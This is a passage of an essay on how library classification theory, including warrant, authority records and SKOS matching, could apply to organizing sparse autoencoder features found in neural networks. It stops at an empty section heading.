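# What library classification theory offers for organizing features found in neural networks

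## Neural network features and library classification: the background

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside trained neural networks. One of their main products is the feature dictionary, a list of patterns in a network's internal activity. Many of these patterns correspond to something a person would recognize, such as a particular bridge, plural nouns, or errors in computer code. The lists now run to millions of entries, which users have to name, group and search. Library classification, the practice of arranging documents by subject so that readers can find them, is a much older attempt at the same tasks. Librarians have argued since the nineteenth century over which subjects should have their own class, how finely to divide them and whose names to use. How much of what they learned applies to features depends first on what features are and what a library scheme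 is for.

### From activations to features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers called activations. If each number belonged to one unit, a neuron, and each neuron stood for something, a list of neurons would serve as an index to the model.

Most neurons do not respond to just one concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in the vision network Inception v1 that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Another, in a small language model, responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One likely cause is superposition. Under this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, meaning a weighted combination of neurons. The directions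 overlap because there are more of them than neurons, but this does little harm as long as only a few features are active at a time.

Crowding may not be the only reason neurons mix unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues also trained models in which only one neuron could fire at once, and single neurons still responded to unrelated things. They explain this with a toy case that has one on-off neuron and four equally likely patterns, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one pattern, the average prediction loss is about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss falls to about 0.7. Training reduces loss, so here it favours a neuron that mixes two patterns over one that responds to a single pattern.

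A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second and much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns the activation vector $x$ into one number for each feature in the dictionary:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ and $b_i$ are learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero, so a feature is either off or on to some degree. The decoder then rebuilds the original vector by adding up the directions $d_i$ of the active features, each in proportion to its activity, plus a constant:

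$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts all of these numbers so as to make one quantity small, on average, over a very large sample of activations. When every direction has length one, that quantity is

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term measures the error of the reconstruction. The second charges for activity, and $\lambda$ sets the price.

A case with two neurons and three features shows the effect. Suppose the activation vector is (3, 4) and the dictionary holds the directions (1, 0), which tracks bridges, (0, 1), which tracks San Francisco, and (0.6, 0.8), which tracks the Golden Gate Bridge. Let the three encoder weights be (1, −1), (−2, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with every constant at zero. The encoder computes −1, −2 and 5, and ReLU turns these into 0, 0 and 5. The decoder multiplies the third direction by 5 and gets (3, 4) back exactly. With $\lambda$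 at 0.1, the total loss is 0.5. Setting the bridge feature to 3 and the San Francisco feature to 4 would also rebuild the vector exactly, but the loss would be 0.7, so training favours the single narrow feature. It also favours setting that feature slightly too low, because 4.95 instead of 5 reduces the loss to 0.4975 despite a small reconstruction error. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, notes that this shrinkage is a known side effect of penalizing total activity.

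The formula does not refer to meaning. In the example, the Golden Gate Bridge gets an entry because using one entry incurs a smaller penalty than using two, whether or not a person would consider it the better concept. Lamsiyah and colleagues make the general point that the objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and that a claim to have recovered a particular structure from the model needs separate evidence.

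### How large the dictionaries are, and how people use them

The number of features in a dictionary is its width, and the average number active on one token is its L0. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons. Within a year, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on one middle layer, with fewer than 300 features active on an average token. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never fired on a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million that did. The dictionaries were also incomplete, since their reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations but left the rest unexplained.

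A model can have many dictionaries. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) contains more than 400 SAEs and over 30 million features, many of which probably overlap. For its successor, *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs at three places in every layer of five Gemma 3 models, with widths from about 16,000 to about a million and L0 between 10 and 150. They used a newer objective that penalizes the number of active features rather than their total strength. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, DeepMind's team had by then moved its own fundamental research away from SAEs, but it released the dictionaries for others to use. Other groups have kept producing dictionaries for newer models such as Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5.

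An SAE produces features without names. To find out what a feature represents, a person can read the passages on which it fires most strongly. For feature 31,164,353 in the largest Claude dictionary, those passages mention the Golden Gate Bridge. Reading passages by hand is practical for a few dozen features, but *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) estimates that current SAEs yield between a hundred thousand and ten million per model. Researchers therefore use another language model to do this, which is called automated labelling. The short text it writes for each feature is the feature's label.

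Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) give a typical example of the whole routine in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*. They ran 1.7 million sentences through the small open model SmolLM2 and, for each of 36,864 features, kept the 16 contexts in which it fired most strongly. They marked the tokens that activated the feature, gave the contexts to GPT5-mini, and asked for a description that was "concise but not too vague". One label describes references to keyboard keys and shortcuts, and another describes instructions to act on a screen, especially the verb "click". They then converted each label into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, so that features with similar labels sit close together on a map.

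Most users find features through a search page. Neuronpedia, the main public one, has more than 50 million entries. A user can type a phrase to get the entries whose labels are closest in meaning, or paste in a passage, have a model process it, and see which entries respond most strongly. Each entry has its own page with its strongest examples, the output tokens it makes more likely, how often it fires, and a box for trying new text. The label at the top of the page is a guess, and Lamsiyah and colleagues treat any such description as a hypothesis about when the feature fires or what it does. Researchers have devised several ways of scoring these descriptions.

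Search works well for people who know what to ask for, but it is much less useful for seeing what a dictionary contains, which families of features it has, or what is missing. Marcílio-Jr and Eler find no principled way to organize or survey the full set of features, and they try to provide one with their map.

### What a library scheme does

The International Society for Knowledge Organization (ISKO) follows the library theorist Elaine Svenonius in saying that catalogues aim both to bring like items together and to tell particular items apart. These aims conflict. A class called "Science" groups many books but barely distinguishes them, while a separate class for every book would distinguish them all but group none.

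Libraries pursue the two aims with several tools. Mazzocchi's *Knowledge organization system (KOS)* sorts these tools by structure and function. A classification scheme consists of classes, each with a fixed place among the others, and a notation that records those places as codes. In the Dewey Decimal Classification, which first appeared in 1876, a book on the birds of France gets the number 598.0944. The first three digits stand for birds, 09 marks a geographical division, and 44 means France. The code places the book beside other books on birds, whatever its title or language.

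Subject headings group books under a single name for each subject. A library that uses the heading "Automobiles" also files books about "cars" and "motor vehicles" there, so the reader has to find only one word. A list of permitted headings is called a controlled vocabulary. A thesaurus is a controlled vocabulary that also records which terms are broader than others, which are equivalent, and which are merely associated. The alphabetical index to the classification scheme lets a reader look up an ordinary word and find each place where the subject appears.

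The index matters because every arrangement separates some works on the same subject. Dewey's scheme divides first by discipline, so works on water end up in chemistry, geology, commerce, religion and half a dozen other places. The Danish information scientist Hjørland quotes the scheme's introduction on this point in *Knowledge organization (KO)*. Works on heat are likewise split between physics and engineering, and the index can list both places but cannot put the works on one shelf.

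Some of this awkwardness comes from physical shelving. A printed book can stand in only one place, so a shelving scheme has to arrange all subjects in a single line, a restriction that Hjørland thinks retrieval alone would not require. *General Classification for Digital Knowledge* (2026) defends the single line even for digital collections, arguing that one address per work helps people browse and helps the person or program that must file the next item. Neural network features don't take up shelf space, so there is little reason to apply library rules to them that exist only because books do.

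### Finding things and describing nature

A botanist's taxonomy of plants can look like a library's arrangement of books about plants, but the taxonomy is judged by whether it gets the kinship of plants right, and the library scheme by whether readers can find the books. *Is an all-purpose classification possible?* (Gnoli, 2025) gives an example from the Colon Classification, devised by the Indian librarian S. R. Ranganathan. The scheme puts rice and bamboo together in its botany class, since both are grasses, but separates them in its agriculture class, with rice under food and bamboo under fabric.

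Gnoli argues for schemes in which a concept keeps one constant code that can combine with any other, because someone who studies how climate affects the rice trade needs rice both as a plant and as a commodity. Hjørland replied in ISKO's *Purposefulness of classification* that every classification, including those that claim to be neutral, serves some purposes better than others. For example, sorting rocks by weight helps someone who has to post them but is of little use to a geologist.

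The dispute matters for feature dictionaries because nobody has settled whether a model is really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. Bricken and colleagues say they are agnostic, though they take the recurrence of similar features in different models as a sign of some independent existence. McDougall and colleagues call the learned directions "latents" to avoid confusing them with the conceptual features that a model may or may not contain. Someone building a search page can group its entries in any way that helps users without taking a position on this question, but a researcher who presents the same groups as the model's own concepts needs evidence that a librarian never has to produce.

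### The correspondence, and where it is loose

The comparison rests on four main pairs, none of which matches exactly. An input text corresponds to a document, a feature to an index term, a label to a heading, and the labelling model to the indexer, the person who decides what a document is about and assigns terms to it.

| In a library | In a feature dictionary | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
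| Document | Input text | An indexer usually describes a whole work. A feature fires on single tokens in their context. |
| Index term | Feature | People choose index terms. Training produces features, and a second run may produce different ones. |
| Assignment of a term to a document | Activity of a feature on a text | A term normally applies or does not. A feature fires by degrees. |
| Heading | Label | A heading names one subject. Several features may carry the same label. |
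| Indexer | Labelling model | The SAE's encoder matches features to texts. The labelling model only names them. |

The largest difference is in the last row, where it is easy to miss. An indexer starts with a vocabulary whose terms already have meanings and asks which of them suit the book. An SAE reverses this order. The encoder assigns every feature to every text before anyone knows what the features mean, and the labelling model then tries to work out the meanings from the assignments. This is like inheriting a library catalogue of numbered codes with no key, and having to work out what each code means by reading the books. Library advice on choosing good names should still apply fairly well, but advice on deciding which terms to admit is harder to apply, since whoever writes the labels did not choose the features.

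Features also affect a model's output. Templeton and colleagues changed what Claude 3 Sonnet wrote by turning individual features up or down. A feature's label may therefore have to describe both the text that activates the feature and the output that the feature promotes. A library heading has no counterpart to the second, because assigning a heading to a book does not change the book.

The history of librarianship gives another reason for caution. Hjørland quotes the retrieval researcher Stephen Robertson on the competition between thesauri and methods that count and compare words: "statistical approaches won, simply". Searching labels by similarity of meaning is also a statistical approach, and it may be enough for someone who only wants to look up a known concept. Hjørland still thinks that serious searching, in medicine for instance, requires organized databases. For features, the better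 argument for organization is probably Marcílio-Jr and Eler's, that a search box gives no overview of what it searches.

Few projects have used library theory directly, though some do similar work. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes Atlas, a system for marking up training text with more than 33,000 concepts, whose makers merged duplicate concepts into a single list and arranged it in a hierarchy. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) refers to work on taxonomy building from the neighbouring field of information systems. The link to library theory is mostly an inference that connects a principle from librarianship with a measurement interpretability researchers made for some other reason, so the connection needs its own justification.

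## What exactly is being classified

A feature's page on Neuronpedia combines four different things: the numbered feature, its pattern of activity across tokens, the concept a person recognizes in that pattern (such as the Golden Gate Bridge), and the label. Any of these can change while others stay the same. Training a new SAE produces new features but doesn't change the concept of the bridge. The same feature may also get a new label if a researcher switches to another labelling model.

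Ranganathan, who designed the Colon Classification, made a similar separation for libraries. According to ISKO, he divided the work of classification into three planes: the idea plane for concepts, the verbal plane for terminology and the notational plane for symbols. In Dewey's scheme, for example, the concept of birds belongs to the idea plane, the word "birds" to the verbal plane and the number 598 to the notational plane. *Ranganathan's Three Planes of Work* (Exner, 2006) quotes him on the advantage of numbers over words, which is that each number stands for a single idea, with "the total absence of homonyms and synonyms".

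If we extend Ranganathan's three planes to a feature dictionary, the idea plane holds the concept, the verbal plane holds the label, and the notational plane holds the feature number. The pattern of activity is not in any of the planes, just as the books shelved under a class number are not part of the classification scheme.

Feature numbers fall well short of Ranganathan's standard. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) describes a single feature that fires on mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and questions about the Transformers robots. The numbers also mean nothing outside their own dictionary. Reordering the features of an SAE changes their numbers without changing what the network computes. Feature 598 in one dictionary has no connection with feature 598 in another, unlike the Dewey number 598, which means birds in every library that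 uses the system.

Exner advises working out which plane a problem belongs to, because each plane has its own tools. Suppose two dictionaries each contain a feature labelled "medical terms". Better instructions for the labelling model may improve both labels, but establishing that the features match requires comparing their directions or their activity.

### The argument that nothing is stable

There is a serious objection to classifying features at all:

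1. A classification needs units that stay the same from one occasion to the next.
2. The units of a feature classification are the features in a dictionary.
3. Those features change with the random seed, the width of the dictionary and the training data.
4. So a feature classification has nothing stable to classify.

Most of the experimental work concerns the claim that features change. An SAE starts training from random weights, which are determined by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and changed only the seed.

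Paulo and Belrose compared the dictionaries by pairing every feature in one with a unique feature in the other, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. This measure is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. They made one pairing from the encoder weights and another from the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of about 46 degrees or less). Only 42% of features met this standard. For dictionaries of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, only 30% did. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight.

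Many of the unmatched features made sense, so they shouldn't all be dismissed as noise. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting the feature's activity. The partner assigned to it in the second dictionary fires on single characters inside longer words. Someone who catalogued only the second dictionary might never learn that the citation feature exists.

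How much the seed matters depends on the kind of SAE. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap among ReLU SAEs, the kind described earlier, than among TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features on each token. Earlier studies of smaller ReLU dictionaries on GPT-2 reported that more than 90% of features were shared. Overlap also rose with longer training and fell as dictionaries grew.

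In a larger experiment, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. To see which features were unstable, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to a given feature. On average, a feature reappeared in about three quarters of the other runs. Roughly 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The two experiments differ in model, width and matching rule, so the gap between 42% and three quarters can't be attributed to any one of these.

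The unstable features mattered less to the reconstruction. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable features, and 38.9% of their labels contained the word "substring", compared with 11.3% for stable features. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random sets of each kind, taking four unstable features for every stable one to compensate for how rarely the unstable ones fired. Removing the stable features still did far more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions.

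Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of one run jointly cover much the same region of activation space as those of another. Similarly, two people can draw different pairs of axes on a sheet of paper, and either pair is enough to locate every point on it. They reproduced the effect with artificial data built from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Nearly every run recovered the other 80, while each of the 20 appeared in only about a quarter of the runs. This mechanism may not account for every unstable feature in a real model. Where it does, it is probably better to catalogue the region than the individual features, because which features a run finds there depends partly on the seed.

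### Wider dictionaries and more data

Changing the width raises a different issue, because a larger dictionary has room for more features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the extra features carry new information or only divide up what a smaller dictionary already has. Its method, called stitching, inserts a feature from the larger dictionary into the smaller one and measures the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the feature adds information the smaller dictionary lacked. If it rises, the two dictionaries overlap and the stitched version represents the same information twice. The method then replaces the smaller dictionary's overlapping features with the larger one's versions.

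Testing every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues sorted features by cosine similarity. They compared two GPT-2 dictionaries, one with 768 features and one with 1,536, and treated 657 features of the larger as new because their cosine similarity with every feature of the smaller was below 0.7. One of these fires on the phrase "make sure", and the most similar features in the smaller dictionary have a cosine similarity with it of only about 0.3. The smaller dictionary's mean squared error was 2.703 on inputs where this feature was inactive and 3.292 where it was active. The larger dictionary's error rose less, from 2.225 to 2.518.

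Leask and colleagues moved step by step from 768 features to 12,288 by adding new features and then swapping overlapping groups. On average, both kinds of step improved the reconstruction. They concluded that probably no SAE width yields a canonical set of features, meaning one that is unique, complete and made of indivisible parts. A further experiment broke features of a large dictionary into simpler components, which is evidence that the features are not indivisible.

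The 657 new features are good evidence that the smaller dictionary was incomplete, but weak evidence of instability. Doubling the width adds 768 places, so half of the larger dictionary would be new even if every old feature survived unchanged. The sceptic's argument depends on how many of the old features disappear.

Peng and colleagues measured this for two text-embedding models, which turn a whole passage into one vector. They trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in all five larger dictionaries. When they compared activity instead of direction, the figures were about 60% for one model and 66% for the other. They explain this by proposing that the model builds its representations from a fixed set of features, and that larger dictionaries recover more of them, beginning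 with the most common. The percentages may differ for the token-by-token activations of a chat model.

Peng and colleagues trained SAEs of the same width on five collections of text and found that between 26% and 59% of directions matched from one collection to another. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) instead varied the amount of data. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. By a rule like Paulo and Belrose's, only 2.2% of the features in one type of SAE for Gemma 2 2B matched the reference at 5 million tokens, and 28.9% matched at 50 million. For ReLU SAEs on the same model, the share rose from 28.4% to 47.3%. The SAEs often reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference long before their features were close to matching it.

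Ghosh and colleagues also report a much looser measure, on which 66.6% of features already had a counterpart at 5 million tokens. It counts a feature as matched when the encoder and decoder pairings give it the same partner, however weak the resemblance. One such pair matches a feature for medical topics, particularly cancer, with a feature for mathematical expressions and code. Another reason to discount the measure is that some of the agreement may come from the runs starting with the same random weights. Two of the three pairs they print have the same feature number in both dictionaries, which would otherwise be a strange coincidence.

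In these experiments, many features change from one dictionary to the next and many recur, in proportions that depend on the SAE and on how strictly one defines a match. This supports a weaker premise than the sceptic needs, but it is still a problem for anyone who attaches a class directly to a feature number, because the next dictionary may have no feature that belongs in that class.

### Attaching classes to concepts

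On the library view, the units to classify are concepts rather than features. Each concept has a class, and a cataloguer then maps the matching features from each dictionary to that class.

Libraries have long needed an arrangement of this kind because their schemes change. In the 1980s, Dewey's editors moved computing from 001.6 to 004–006. The subject stayed the same, so a table matching old numbers to new ones was enough. A table that links one scheme to another, such as Dewey to the Library of Congress Classification, is called a crosswalk. For names, libraries keep authority records. The record for Mark Twain gives the form of the name that the catalogue uses, lists Samuel Clemens as a variant and cites the evidence that they are the same man. A reader who looks up either name can find all the books.

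An authority record for features could work in much the same way. It would contain a definition of the concept, a preferred label and a list of matching features. Each entry in the list would give the feature's model, layer, dictionary and number, the kind of match and the evidence for it. The record for country names in Supreme Court citations would list feature 12,314 in Paulo and Belrose's first dictionary and include a note that a search of the second had found no match. If another SAE were trained, a line for it would be added to the record, and the existing lines would still be useful.

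The comparison with Dewey is imperfect because renumbering computing left the books unchanged, whereas training a new SAE changes both the features' numbers and their patterns of activity. The model and any set of texts that researchers choose to run through it do stay the same, so a sensible authority file would include a fixed set of passages for each concept, some that should activate a matching feature and some that should not. Cataloguers could then test a new dictionary's features on these passages, whatever their numbers or labels.

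Gerasimov and colleagues built something like the merging stage of such a file, though for a different purpose. They pooled features from many runs, removed near-duplicates and estimated how often each remaining feature reappeared. They made a new dictionary from the 16,384 most repeatable features. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary dictionary. But they merged features entirely by direction, without having to decide whether two features stood for the same idea.

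### Exact, close, broader and narrower matches

A mapping is more useful if it records how well two entries correspond. The Simple Knowledge Organization System (SKOS), a web standard for publishing vocabularies, has terms for this. An exact match links concepts that are interchangeable across a wide range of uses, while a close match links concepts that are interchangeable only for some. Broader and narrower matches link concepts when one includes the other.

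For example, Leask and colleagues found one feature in each of their two GPT-2 dictionaries with a cosine of 0.99 between them. Both features fire strongly on the same inputs and promote similar output tokens, so a cataloguer could reasonably record an exact match. The cataloguer would record the larger dictionary's "make sure" feature as having no match in the smaller.

The other relations depend on how far the activity of two features overlaps. If $A$ is the set of tokens on which the smaller dictionary's feature fires, and $B$ the set for the larger dictionary's feature, the cataloguer needs two proportions:

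$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A|} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{|A \cap B|}{|B|}$$

The labels and counts in this table are invented to show how the proportions separate the four cases.

| Smaller dictionary | Larger dictionary | Tokens in common | Share of $A$ | Share of $B$ | The larger dictionary's feature is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates (1,000 tokens) | Dates (990) | 980 | 98% | 99% | an exact match |
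| Legal language (1,000) | Courts and judges (900) | 750 | 75% | 83% | a close match |
| Numbers (1,000) | Years (300) | 290 | 29% | 97% | a narrower match |
| Red (250) | Colour words (1,000) | 240 | 96% | 24% | a broader match |

SKOS sets no percentages, so whoever builds the mapping has to choose and publish the cut-offs. Cosine similarity alone can't determine the type of match, because it gives the same value whichever feature comes first, while "broader than" holds in only one direction. A cosine of 0.8 might belong to a close, broader or narrower match.

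Counting tokens can also miss related features. Paulo and Belrose mention that a general feature for words that start with L may fail to fire on "lion" when a more specific feature for that word fires instead. The counts would then show little or no overlap, even though the first concept includes the second. To catch such cases, the cataloguer has to compare the features' concepts as well as their activity.

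Some features need more than one match. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a small dictionary that has separate features for three colours and three shapes, and a larger one with a feature for each of the nine combinations. The larger dictionary's "blue square" has two broader matches in the smaller one, "blue" and "square". A method that allows each feature only one match would drop one of them.

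SKOS lets users chain exact matches, so if A exactly matches B and B exactly matches C, then A exactly matches C. It does not allow this for close matches. The same rule makes sense for features, because two directions can each have a cosine of 0.7 with a third and still be about 91 degrees apart, with a cosine near zero. If both had a cosine of 0.99 with the third, their cosine with each other would be at least 0.96. An authority file that linked features through a chain of 0.7 matches could therefore group unrelated features under one concept.

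### Whether the concepts belong to the model

Defining the classes by concept answers the objection about stability, but people have to supply the concepts. If a concept's record listed matching features in twenty dictionaries, that would show the concept is a convenient way to group those features, but the model might still divide things differently when it computes an answer.

Peng and colleagues' theory offers one way to close this gap. If a model builds its representations from a fixed stock of features, then features that keep reappearing are good candidates for that stock. For comparison, the researchers used principal component analysis, an older method of finding directions in data. At most 15% of its directions matched between collections of text, so similarity between the texts is unlikely to explain all of the overlap among SAEs. But the theory assumes the fixed stock from the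 outset, and some of the recurrence could arise because every SAE in the comparison was trained to favor sparse descriptions.

Lamsiyah and colleagues treat whether a feature recurs, what it means and whether the model uses it as separate questions that need separate tests. A plausible label doesn't show that the model uses a feature, since even SAEs trained on a randomly initialized GPT-2 can produce features whose labels score well. Changing a feature and watching the output is better evidence, but it can also mislead. In one experiment that Lamsiyah and colleagues describe, researchers altered a direction that combined a component that tracked the concept but had no effect on the output with a normally dormant component that could affect it. The intervention changed the model's answer through a route the model had not been using before.

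A researcher who wants to know how the model itself divides the world should pay particular attention to the features that match no concept on the list. Some will be accidents of training, but others may reflect distinctions that people do not make. A catalogue that kept only the successful matches would omit them.

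## Warrant: what justifies giving a concept a class of its own

If classes belong to concepts, someone has to decide which concepts get one, because no scheme has room for them all. "Gold" seems an obvious candidate and "gold coins found in Kent" a doubtful one. Librarians call the justification for such a decision its warrant. The standard definition comes from a 1986 article by the classification researcher Clare Beghtol, which *Semantic Warrant* (Kwaśnik, 2010) quotes at length. Beghtol treats warrant as the authority that a scheme's designer relies on, first to defend and later to check decisions about which classes to include, what order to put them in and how far to divide them.

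The same evidence therefore justifies adding a class and lets someone else check years later whether to keep it. Kwaśnik has her students ask of any classification why these concepts are in it and who says so. For a feature dictionary, most of the answer lies in the training text, which is close to the oldest answer librarians gave.

### Hulme's rule about iron and gold

E. Wyndham Hulme, librarian of the British Patent Office, set out the principle he called literary warrant in 1911. *The principle of semantic warrant and the study of language* records that he saw two possible foundations for a book classification: the nature of the subject matter, or the way actual books group it. His test case was chemistry, where the periodic table offers a ready-made list of classes, one for each element, with the best scientific authority behind it. But in a passage quoted in Hjørland's *Literary warrant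 (and other kinds of warrant)* (2007), Hulme objected that hardly any books about single elements existed. Nobody had yet published a monograph on the chemistry of iron or of gold, so neither metal should have a class, despite its place in the periodic table. A heading was justified "only when a literature in book form has been shown to exist".

He added a second condition, which people often forget. A heading is valid to the extent that it accurately describes the subject matter its books share.

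Hulme did not say how many books a topic needs to justify its own class. Barité (2018), in *Literary Warrant*, found that Dewey's editors have used a threshold of about twenty works since at least 1958. They mention topics below that threshold in a note under a broader class, where a topic has what they call "standing room" until its literature grows. The Library of Congress creates a heading as soon as a cataloguer encounters the first work on a distinct topic, but assigns a work headings only for topics that take up at least a fifth of it.

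The rule keeps a scheme small. Astronomers have named 1,517 craters on the moon, and Barité asks whether an astronomy thesaurus should list them all when only a few have attracted much study. The rule also leaves odd gaps. One edition of a thesaurus for information science had a term for the Netherlands but none for Portugal or Romania, because its source publications had not discussed them. Hjørland gives a stranger example from Denmark. A 1969 dissertation on autokinesis, the illusion that a still point of light in the dark is moving, was enough to put that illusion in the index of the Danish Decimal Classification, which had no class for visual illusions in general.

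Literary warrant can also be circular. In *Epistemic warrant for categorizational activities and the development of controlled vocabularies*, Martínez-Ávila and Budd (2017) argue that a scheme leaves out a topic without publications, and that the omission in turn affects how much people study and publish on it. Their example is queer theory, whose scholars used terms that were missing from the Library of Congress vocabularies.

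### Other authorities

*Towards a General Conception of Warrants* (Barité, 2019) counts 21 kinds of warrant in the library literature. Many are variants of one another, and four besides Hulme's cover most of the range. The case for giving gold its own class differs under each of them.

Scientific or philosophical warrant rests on agreement among specialists. Its main advocate, the American librarian Henry Bliss, expected this agreement to be stable enough to support a fairly permanent scheme. Chemists agree that gold is an element, so gold gets a class even if the library has no book about it. This warrant excludes concepts that specialists still dispute or that no specialists study. The agreement is also less permanent than Bliss hoped. Martínez-Ávila and Budd point out that chemists keep revising even the periodic table.

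Educational warrant justifies a class by how schools and universities divide up what they teach. Bliss treated it as part of scientific warrant, and Beghtol separated the two. Universities can create the divisions that libraries later adopt. The historian Immanuel Wallerstein, whom Hjørland quotes, describes how the social sciences took shape between 1850 and 1945 as universities founded chairs, then departments and degrees, and libraries began to catalogue by discipline. A chemistry course probably supports a class for metals, but hardly one for gold. Educational warrant also gives little support to subjects that fall between departments.

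Cultural warrant justifies a class by the distinctions that matter to a particular community. If a community uses gold in its ceremonies, its scheme might place gold with ritual objects, far from iron. Such a scheme tends to serve outsiders poorly, and even a scheme that its designers believe is neutral can have this fault. Beghtol regarded all other kinds of warrant as special cases of cultural warrant, since every consensus and every literature belongs to some culture.

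User warrant justifies a class by what people ask for. The American standard for controlled vocabularies accepts a concept "because of frequent requests for information" on it. Gold gets a class if enough readers ask for it, even if the library has few books about it. Aаconcept that readers don't know to ask for doesn't get a class. Martínez-Ávila and Budd note that user warrant seems like the opposite of literary warrant but applies the same empirical principle to users instead of documents.

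In practice, librarians mix these kinds of warrant. The Library of Congress Classification, for instance, drew partly on the library's own collection and partly on the scientific outlook of about 1900, and Kwaśnik wonders whether anyone can still say what its warrant is.

### Frequency as the warrant for a feature

Nobody invokes an authority while an SAE trains, but the training objective has an effect much like Hulme's rule, because the loss is an average over many tokens. Suppose a concept occurs on a fraction $p$ of them, and a dedicated feature would lower the loss by $\Delta$ each time. The average loss then falls by

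$$p \times \Delta$$

In the earlier example with two neurons, the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge lowered the loss from 0.7 to 0.5, so $\Delta$ is 0.2. If the bridge comes up on one token in 10,000, the feature reduces the average loss by 0.00002. Suppose another feature lowers the loss by only 0.1 each time, but its concept comes up on one token in 1,000. It reduces the average loss by 0.0001, five times as much. When the dictionary has room for only one of them, training favours the more common concept. Real training adjusts all the features together and never makes this comparison explicitly, so the arithmetic shows only which concept training tends to favour.

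The match with literary warrant is close but imperfect. Hulme required whole books on a subject before giving it a class, whereas in SAE training every passing mention counts. Chemistry books in 1911 must have mentioned gold constantly, even though none was devoted to it. An SAE trained on a model that had learned from those books might well have had a feature for gold, even though Hulme's scheme had no class for it.

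In their 2024 study of what the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries contained, Templeton and colleagues used chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. They chose concepts that a single unambiguous word could name and whose frequencies in text varied widely. For each concept, they gave the model a short phrase, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five features that responded most strongly on the last token. Claude wrote a label for each feature, and a human rater decided whether any label identified the concept, or part of it, as the main thing the feature responds to. The standard was fairly strict, so a label about mid-twentieth-century physicists such as Feynman would fail, but would just pass if it added "especially Richard Feynman".

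Elements that appear often in the training text almost always had a feature, and rare ones did not. The other three categories showed the same pattern with roughly the same cut-off. Wider dictionaries had features for rarer concepts. In all three, a concept became more likely than not to have a feature at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live features (those that fired at least once in a sample of ten million tokens). When Templeton and colleagues rescaled the frequencies by the number of live features, the results for the three dictionaries fell on roughly the same S-shaped curve.

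We can therefore roughly predict whether a concept will have a feature by multiplying its frequency by the number of live features. The dictionary probably has a feature for the concept if the result is well above 1, and probably lacks one if the result is well below 1. The table shows this calculation for a hypothetical concept that occurs once in five million tokens, using the published widths and shares of dead features.

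| Width of dictionary | Dead features | Live features | Frequency × live features | A feature for the concept is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.03 million | 0.21 | unlikely |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.73 million | 0.55 | somewhat unlikely |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million | 2.3 | likely |

The largest dictionary is eight times as wide as the middle one but has only about 4.3 times as many live features, so coverage of rare concepts grew much more slowly than width. Representing a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would take about a billion live features, about 85 times as many as the largest dictionary has. If 65% of features were still dead at that size, the dictionary would need almost three billion features in total.

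The rule is least reliable for very rare concepts, partly because of how the researchers counted dead features. A concept that appears on one token in a billion has about a 1% chance of appearing in a sample of ten million tokens, so a feature that responded only to that concept would almost certainly be counted as dead. The concept frequencies are also approximate, since a search for "lead" as a metal also finds the verb.

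### Whose literature counts

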